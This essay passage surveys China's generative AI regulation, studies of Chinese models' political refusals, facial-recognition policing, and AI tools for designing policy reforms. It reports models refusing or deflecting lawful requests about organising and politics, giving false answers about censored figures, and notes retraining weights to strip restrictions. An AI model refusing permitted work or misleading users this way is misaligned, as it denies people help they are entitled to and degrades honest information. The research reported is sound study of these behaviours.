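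Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator before launch. A product therefore faces closer checks if it can help people organise. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services by the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 for January and February, and a later Digital Policy Alert notice adds 72 for March and April, for a total of 868.

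A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 gives the details of testing. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, names Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security among its drafters. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values. A developer should:

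- reject a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy";
- keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, with 200 or more for each of those eight kinds of content, and update it every week;
- write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks;
- make sure that at least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers contain none of them.

Developers also need two sets of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second set has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Regulators therefore want models to give acceptable answers about politics rather than refusing whenever it comes up. A model that repeats the official account would look open in any study that only counted refusals.

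The standard is formally a recommendation, but it is meant to support filing and testing. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely, but enforcement has grown. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a 2026 campaign took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content. In July, seven AI services that run directly on phones completed filing. The standard requires such services to check their output against a keyword list, which they update when the phone goes online.

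New rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026, as Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. They add content requirements and safety assessments, but also protections against addiction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Much of the recent regulatory activity has little to do with dissent. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to rules on labelling AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors.

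### What Chinese models refuse

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 per cent.

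Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed the key facts completely, which users may find harder to notice than a refusal. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the GPT models, although BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than GPT. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned for his political writing, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

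Those questions asked for information. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would help people act. They wrote 216 requests about lawful, peaceful politics in sets of three. The three requests in each set differed only in the names of the cities and the government. One concerned China, another a foreign democracy and the third an invented place. The table gives refusal rates for the requests in English for four recent models from each country.

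| | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese models** | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| **American models** | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city names to Chinese ones, it declined and referred the user to official channels. American models were also more cautious about China, perhaps because they treated such requests as dangerous for the user, but the researchers did not test why.

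The Chinese models restricted organising more than criticism. They refused 54 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government, and 42 per cent of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors left much criticism up but removed posts that could bring a crowd together. People who have learned to organise a rally in support of the government could later use those skills to oppose it.

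An independent strike in China would be domestic and need organisers, the two features that raised refusals most. Chinese law recognises only one national union federation, which the Party controls, and the constitution has not included a right to strike since 1982. In 2018, police in Shenzhen detained workers at the manufacturer Jasic who had tried to form their own union branch, and later detained students who supported them. A Chinese model would probably refuse the American packer's counterpart in Shenzhen, but Liu and colleagues' main results pool 18 topics and give no separate figure for strikes.

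The model might also deflect her request, which is less obvious than refusing it. When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, 23 per cent of the Chinese models' political answers were deflections, such as recommending official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. The gap in outright refusals between requests about China and requests about a foreign country fell from 62 percentage points in English to about 20 in Chinese. An audit that used only English, or counted only refusals, would therefore be misleading.

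### Legal pressure or training data

These results could come from the law or from what the models read. Decades of censorship have removed many accounts of protest from the Chinese internet, and a model may know little about events that it never saw described. Pan and Xu made three comparisons to separate the explanations:

1. If training data were the whole cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. Models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.
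2. Weaker technology or different customers should affect all questions alike. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed a good deal.
3. The ChatGLM version they tested came out before the Measures took effect, and it refused least of the four Chinese models. But it also had academic origins, which might explain the difference.

Pan and Xu say that this does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. The first comparison is also weaker than it looks, because developers can choose and filter English training data too. Liu and colleagues' matched requests rule out general caution as the explanation for the China gap, but they don't show how the models learned to treat China differently. Three of the Chinese models correctly identified 95 per cent of the purely critical requests as involving no organising, yet often refused them anyway. Developers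 may refuse broadly because one forbidden answer could harm them more than many unnecessary refusals.

Some influence comes through training data. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship bias in every model it evaluated. Fortune (2026) reported on research in *Nature* into how Chinese state media reaches American models through training data. The research included a case study of more than three million Chinese-language documents in one open dataset. Fortune said there was no evidence that Beijing had deliberately manipulated the American companies' models. Refusals can also have causes other than censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) sometimes counted an answer as a refusal when the model merely said it did not know the politician in question.

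The best evidence of legal pressure comes from the regulator. In its public report on a 2025 campaign, which Pan and Xu quote, the Cyberspace Administration credited companies including 360 with getting better at blocking politically sensitive content. This confirms that officials press for such changes and that companies make them, but it doesn't show how much of DeepSeek's 36 per cent is due to that pressure. Researchers could learn more by putting the same questions to a company's public service in China and to a private copy of the same model abroad.

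### Models that leave the country

Such a comparison would also help foreign users. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's answers, so anyone can download the model and build on it. Any restriction trained into the weights is copied with them, while a filter on a company's servers affects only people who use that service.

A foreign company could then pass on the restrictions without knowing. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. A travel agency that built its assistant on the model might think the refusal was a technical fault.

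But anyone with the weights can retrain them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Retraining takes money and skill, and somebody has to notice the problem first. It also does little for people in China, because a company that offered the retrained model to the public there would have to file it with the regulator.

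### Facial recognition and unrest

When a chatbot refuses to help with a petition, people can still organise without it, but police can use other kinds of AI to stop them. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 news-based records of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with contracts in which police and other security agencies bought facial-recognition AI. Unrest here includes protests, threats (to boycott, for example) and public demands for aid or a change of policy.

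Roughly 18 more incidents of unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) led security agencies to sign 0.7 more contracts for facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. The average was 1.7 contracts a quarter. Measured in standard deviations, an increase of one in unrest led to an increase of about 0.20 in purchases.

A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for police software, so the link alone doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, because rain or thunder can affect whether people gather on a given day but gives the police no direct reason to buy software months later. They started with 18 weather measures and used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted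 this way led to an even larger rise in purchases, of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The method would fail if weather affected purchases by another route, such as by damaging the local economy, but the result held when they controlled for local output and government revenue.

The purchases' effect on unrest is harder to measure, because police buy most where they expect unrest. The researchers therefore compared how much unrest the same protest-prone weather produced in places with different amounts of AI. An extra standard deviation of accumulated facial-recognition AI cut the weather's effect by a quarter, from 0.92 to 0.69 standard deviations of unrest. When agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by more than half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect modern,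 well-run local government.

The evidence for this second effect is weaker than for the first. Nobody assigned the software to prefectures at random, and in the simplest analysis the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, though it is stronger with some added controls. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. They also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying the software, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. That leaves fewer officers on the street who could decline to act against a crowd, as officials in Leipzig did in 1989.

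### The argument from stability

Chinese officials defend the Measures partly on grounds that any government might give. In a question-and-answer document, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, they cite concerns about false information, privacy, data security and bias, and promise to give development and security equal weight. They also refer to protecting national security and the public interest.

Many of China's 1.4 billion people have reason to value social stability because they remember the Cultural Revolution, when Mao encouraged students to attack teachers and officials and the country came close to civil war. Since 1978, economic reform has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, and Party leaders credit political order with making this possible. Deng Xiaoping told President George H. W. Bush in February 1989 that China's overriding need was stability. On this view, AI that can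 quickly write huge numbers of convincing rumours endangers reform as well as the Party, and citizens who have lived through chaos may sincerely agree.

This has much in common with Burke's fear of revolution, but a Burkean would have to show not only that disorder is dangerous but also that the institutions have learned from the people living under them. Burke would hardly have supported the way the Party took power in 1949, by sweeping away an older order. A defender can answer that the Party has since governed for more than 75 years and changed course dramatically, and that this record shows it has learned.

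Some of that learning came from people who broke the rules. In 1978, eighteen households in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided their collective's land into family plots and promised to raise the children of anyone who went to prison. Their harvest rose sharply, sympathetic officials protected them, and within a few years family farming had spread across the country. If the villagers had asked an AI model bound by today's Measures to draft their agreement, the Measures would have given it a strong reason to refuse, because collective farming was then central to the socialist system.

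China has also suffered when criticism stopped. In 1959 Mao purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the Great Leap Forward. Other officials learned to keep quiet, the policy continued, and by most estimates the famine killed tens of millions of people. In November 2022, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid restrictions, and the government dropped most of them the next month. The cost of the restrictions and the spread of the virus also contributed to that decision, but the protests clearly showed the government that the public was angry.

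The government has other ways to hear complaints, including petition offices and telephone hotlines, and its censors have often tolerated criticism that alerts leaders to corrupt or failing officials. Liu and colleagues argue that the models preserve less of this information than the older system, because they refuse much criticism that involves no organising. Officials could try to recover some of it from companies' records of users' questions, but people who expect officials to read their questions will ask fewer honest ones.

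Facial recognition creates the same difficulty. Beraja and colleagues found a similar effect when they looked at public demands separately from protests and threats. If a prefecture grows quieter after its police install the software, its officials cannot tell from the quiet alone whether they have solved people's problems or people have become afraid to mention them.

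## Reform by small steps: AI used to design and test policy changes

A government that frightens people out of complaining can no longer tell whether its policies work. The philosopher Karl Popper made this point in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) while arguing for reforming society by small steps instead of by grand plans like Tanzania's. AI could make such steps easier to design and test, and researchers have built several systems for this purpose.

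### Popper and Lindblom

Popper called his method piecemeal social engineering. A reformer picks an urgent problem, such as unemployment or disease, changes one institution to reduce it, and compares the actual results with the expected ones. Popper thought people agree more readily about what is making them miserable than about what an ideal society would look like.

Small steps make errors easier to find. If a health ministry changes only how it pays hospitals and waiting times rise, it has a fair idea of the cause. Nobody would know which change to undo if the ministry had made fifty that year. A large plan also upsets so many people at once that its leaders learn to ignore complaints, including those that would have shown the plan was failing.

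The American political scientist Charles Lindblom drew similar advice from how officials work. In a 1959 article, *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, he argued that no official can list every aim and option before choosing. Officials compare the present policy with a few slightly different ones, try one, and expect to return to the problem. They can agree on a policy without agreeing on its aims. Lindblom noted that liberals in Congress supported wider old-age insurance to strengthen welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it to weaken unions' demands for private pensions.

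Officials who work this way will overlook some consequences. Lindblom thought this was tolerable where every important interest had a watchdog to object, but tenants with no vote on the guest limit have none. In a 1979 sequel, he conceded that the process works poorly on the largest questions, such as the distribution of wealth, partly because privileged groups influence what everyone else thinks is worth discussing.

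Neither Popper nor Lindblom advised leaving things alone. Popper wrote that piecemeal reform could include a new constitution, and that a series of steps towards more equal incomes might change the class structure. Lindblom thought a quick series of small changes could transform a society faster than occasional large changes.

In the tenant's building, a piecemeal reformer might raise the limit to fifteen nights on one staircase for six months and record hot water use and complaints. An agent that refuses to help change the limit produces no such record. A procedural conservative would be satisfied once the board approved the trial, but Popper would also want the board to read the results and be ready to change course.

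### A sharing rule that players voted on

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues had an AI design a rule for sharing money and then let people vote on it. Groups of four played an online investment game for real money. In each round, one player received ten coins and the other three each received the same amount, between two and ten. Everyone chose how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among the players.

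Suppose one player has ten coins, three others have two each, and everyone contributes everything. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6. A rule that pays people in proportion to the number of coins they contribute gives the rich player 16 and the others 3.2 each. A rule that pays people according to the fraction of their own coins they contribute gives everyone 6.4. But under the second rule the rich player does better by keeping all ten coins. The fund then reaches only 9.6 coins, and the others get 3.2 each, the same as under the first rule.

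The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then trained the AI to find the rule that won the most votes from these virtual players, tested it on real people, and used the new data to improve it. The resulting rule paid players mainly according to the share of their own coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

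This rule won 66.2 per cent of the votes against equal shares, 60.8 per cent against paying players in proportion to the coins they contributed, and 54.5 per cent against paying them according to the share of their own coins they contributed. In the most unequal games, it did no better than that third alternative. It also won 63.3 per cent against rules applied by people whom the researchers had trained and paid to win votes.

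Koster and colleagues chose majority approval as the goal, and they acknowledge that this could let a majority override a minority. They also fixed the starting coins, so the same rich player received ten in every round. The AI could divide only what players put into the fund, which gave the rich player bargaining power that no rule could remove. When the researchers trained another AI on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings, it produced a rule for unequal games that paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, everyone lost money, and people preferred the first AI's rule. Players did not vote on how many coins each of them started with, and such a vote might have gone differently.

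### Taxes in a simulated economy

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulated an economy in which four or ten AI agents gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for income. Some agents earned more per house than others. An AI planner set the income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and divided the revenue equally among the agents. The agents learned to maximise their own well-being after tax, while the planner learned which rates produced the best overall result.

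The researchers had the planner maximise either the agents' average well-being, with extra weight on those who earned less, or equality multiplied by productivity. With four agents, the planner beat a leading formula from tax theory by more than 8 per cent on the first goal and 12 per cent on the second. With ten agents, the gains were about 2 and 8.6 per cent. An earlier paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported that the planner's taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent compared with no taxes.

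The simulation also revealed problems that the formula does not account for. High earners learned to move income between years to pay less tax. When the rate in the second-highest bracket rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone from the two least skilled agents, so their incomes fell even though they earned far too little to pay that rate themselves. A government could learn about such effects from a simulation without making anyone poorer, but only if real people react as the simulated agents do.

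Zheng and colleagues fixed the income brackets, the agents' skills and the equal division of revenue, and gave the agents no vote on the goal. They said their results were not ready for use as real policy.

### Statements a group can accept

The "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes statements instead of rules. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five:

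1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them.
3. The system runs a simulated election with these rankings and shows the group the leading drafts, which people then rank themselves.
4. People criticise the winner, the system writes revised versions, and the group ranks those.

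People preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were members of the public with some training, not professionals. Agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the percentages for and against, rose by about eight points. Agreement didn't change when people only read one another's opinions. The first draft gave minority views about as much weight as their share of the group, 29 per cent on average, and the revised version gave them 36 per cent.

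A statement that everyone can accept need not favour the status quo. In a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

The researchers set group endorsement as the goal and chose the questions, avoiding those likely to provoke offensive comments. Participants did not hear from experts, talk to one another or decide anything. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that offering technology as a fix for deliberation takes the politics out of it. Other critics think the machine's design gives agreement too much weight. Tenants and owners might all endorse a statement that the building should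 be "welcoming and quiet" and still have a ten-night limit.

A follow-up by the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, points out that designers could change how the simulated election counts votes, for instance to give minorities more weight. It also warns that the model may predict preferences less accurately for people who don't write standard English. To argue for faster consultation, it describes how patients, doctors and experts in the United States took twenty years to negotiate a fairer formula for allocating donated kidneys, though the result was widely praised.

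### What governments have tried

Real policy uses of AI in 2025 and 2026 have been more modest, mostly gathering opinions and evidence. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes Engaged California, a state programme that first asked residents how to rebuild after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use policy.

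Weinberg worries about what such summaries lose. If 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them describe its effects on one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may reduce their concern to "community impact" or omit it. Few public bodies have staff who could spot this, and private suppliers often control the software.

In Britain, the innovation charity Nesta has tested a tool that finds and summarises research on policy options. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports that the pilots included 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* (2026) describes a tool that tries out government messages on AI personas to check whether citizens will understand them. The tool does not test whether citizens would want the policy being announced.

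AI may contribute more by measuring policies that already exist. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) used American tax records from 1999 to 2025 to predict what people in job-training programmes would have earned without the training. When checked against 37 randomised trials, the predictions had errors about as small as those of the trials. Officials could use such estimates to compare programmes in many places without running a new trial in each.

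Chetty and colleagues also found that one programme's effects could vary greatly between places and years. A successful pilot in one city is therefore weaker evidence for another than officials might hope. The method also needs records of past participants, so it cannot evaluate an untried reform. An adviser that recommends only what such data support will tend to favour improved versions of existing policies.

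### Different rules for different communities

A more ambitious proposal would apply local trial and error to AI itself. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, reject the assumption that people with enough time and information would converge on one set of values. They treat disagreement as permanent and ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values. They think AI should fit into the arrangements that let people who disagree live together, such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise.

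They propose giving AI systems more information about their setting, and letting communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society. A comedy writer's AI assistant could then make jokes that would be out of place on a company's help desk. They also propose that the systems keep learning from people's approval and disapproval, and that users, app developers, platforms and regulators share authority, so that no single body decides what is appropriate everywhere.

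This would suit the tenant if "community" included her. If the owners' board customised the building's assistant, it would learn that an eleventh guest night is inappropriate, and the board's continued disapproval would reinforce that. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a social order can last because of coercion, inertia or the self-interest of powerful people. They propose overlapping authorities as a remedy. A tenant who loses at the board could appeal to a city regulator or use her own assistant, much as federal officials enforced school desegregation against local wishes. But a reform that needs approval from several authorities may fail because any one of them can veto it.

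Commenters on an online AI safety forum raised a more basic objection to this proposal and to a similar one presented as conservative. They argued that existing norms will not survive superintelligence. People tolerate rules they dislike partly because they depend on one another and fear punishment, but a superintelligent system might do neither. The commenters also argued that communities that kept their old ways would lose resources to those that let AI change their ways.

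Leibo and colleagues reply that power-seeking is normal in any society, and that the danger is that one person, company or AI system will gain overwhelming power. They want many separate channels of feedback, which would be harder to capture than one. This is a reasonable aim while people can still switch off or replace an AI system that ignores them, but it offers little help once they can't. Someone therefore still has to make sure beforehand that powerful systems accept correction. Popper's method has the same limit, since a society can learn only from mistakes that it survives and can still reverse.

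### When each reform fails alone

Small steps can also go wrong in an ordinary building. Suppose all the flats share one water bill, and the tenant proposes two reforms: abolishing the guest limit and installing a meter in each flat. The invented scores below measure how well off the residents are overall.

| | Shared water bill | A meter in each flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten-night limit** | 10 | 8 |
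| **No limit** | 8 | 15 |

Lifting only the limit on guests lowers the score to 8, because some residents fill their flats with guests and their neighbours pay for the hot water. Installing only the meters also lowers it to 8, because residents pay for the installation and still can't have guests. Making both reforms brings the score to 15, because residents can have as many guests as they like and pay for the water themselves.

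A board that tests one reform at a time, and keeps it only if the score rises, will reject both reforms and stay at 10. Its measurements are correct, but it wrongly assumes that the two effects can be added together. Each reform alone lowers the score by 2 points, so adding the effects predicts 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 for the pair, when the true score is 15. A cautious agent that proposes one reversible change at a time would make the same mistake, even with good data.

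The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave the general version of this problem in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). An economy has to meet several conditions to reach its best state, and they showed that if it cannot meet one, meeting more of the others may make things worse. A monopoly that pollutes is a standard example. It charges too much and so sells too little, which also limits its pollution. If a government breaks it up without taxing the pollution, prices fall, and output and pollution rise. In the building, the guest limit is a crude remedy for the shared bill, so removing only the limit does harm.

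The theory implies that nobody can tell from general principles whether one more improvement will help while other faults remain. It doesn't favour large plans over small ones, because a bundle of reforms can fail as badly as a single one. Someone still has to work out which changes to combine. Twenty possible reforms make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, far too many to try in a building.

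### Stabilising a system or shifting power

The French social philosopher André Gorz thought the size of a reform mattered less than its effect on who holds power. In *Strategy for Labor* (1964), he distinguished "reformist" reforms, which are limited to what is practicable within the existing system, from "non-reformist" ones, which start from what people need and give them more control. A housing programme could be reformist, if it subsidised private developers, or non-reformist, if it put land and building under public control.

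Raising the guest limit from ten nights to fifteen would be reformist in this sense. It would help the tenant and perhaps make her neighbours less likely to challenge the board. Giving tenants seats on the board would shift power. The higher limit would probably do better in a six-month trial, because residents would notice the extra nights at once, while the new board members might spend the six months learning the rules. Yet the seats could affect every later decision, including any on the guest limit.

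A shift in power is not always an improvement, and it can be hard to reverse because the people who gain power can vote to keep it. So a Burkean has reason to be careful about such shifts. But a method that tests only reforms that are easy to reverse will not change who holds power, even if everyone running the tests is impartial.

Whoever chooses the experiments sets the range of possible change. The board might approve a trial comparing twelve nights with ten and truthfully say that it follows the evidence, but it would have no reason to approve a trial in which tenants vote. An AI planner has the same limitation if its designers let it adjust tax rates but not who owns the wood and stone. The tenant's agent could widen the range by proposing trials the board has not thought of, but an agent that prefers approved actions may wait for the board to suggest trials.

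### Bundles, end dates and pilots

Reformers have partial answers to these problems. The board can avoid the two-policy trap by testing combinations. With forty similar buildings, it could leave ten unchanged, remove the limit in ten, install meters in ten, and do both in the other ten. From 1968 to 1972, American researchers in New Jersey similarly gave poor families one of eight combinations of guaranteed income and the rate at which payments fell as earnings rose. Simulations could help choose which combinations to test in real trials. The AI Economist's planner, for example, adjusted all its tax rates together. But some changes can't be made in small steps. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, all cars had to switch at once.

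Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, make people more willing to try an uncertain policy, but they don't guarantee a real review. Congress gave many of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an end date, then made most of them permanent in 2006. Temporary rules also discourage investment, since few owners would pay for water meters that the board might remove in six months. But sunset clauses can apply to old rules as well as new ones. If the guest limit lapsed every five years unless residents renewed it, its supporters would regularly have to argue for keeping it, as the tenant already has to argue for changing it.

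Reversible pilots work best when people can experience the results before deciding whether to keep the change. Stockholm added bus services in 2005 and charged drivers to enter the city centre from January to July 2006. Most residents had opposed the charge beforehand. Traffic into and out of the zone fell by about a fifth, then rose again when the trial ended, which made it fairly clear that the trial had caused the drop. That September, the city's voters narrowly chose to keep the charge, and it became permanent the next year.

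Several surrounding towns held their own votes, and most people who voted there opposed it. Many of them drove into the city and would have to pay, but the national government went ahead anyway. The tenant could face a similar problem. If the board tried twenty guest nights for six months and then let only the owners vote on the result, the pilot could end on schedule even if every tenant in the building liked it.
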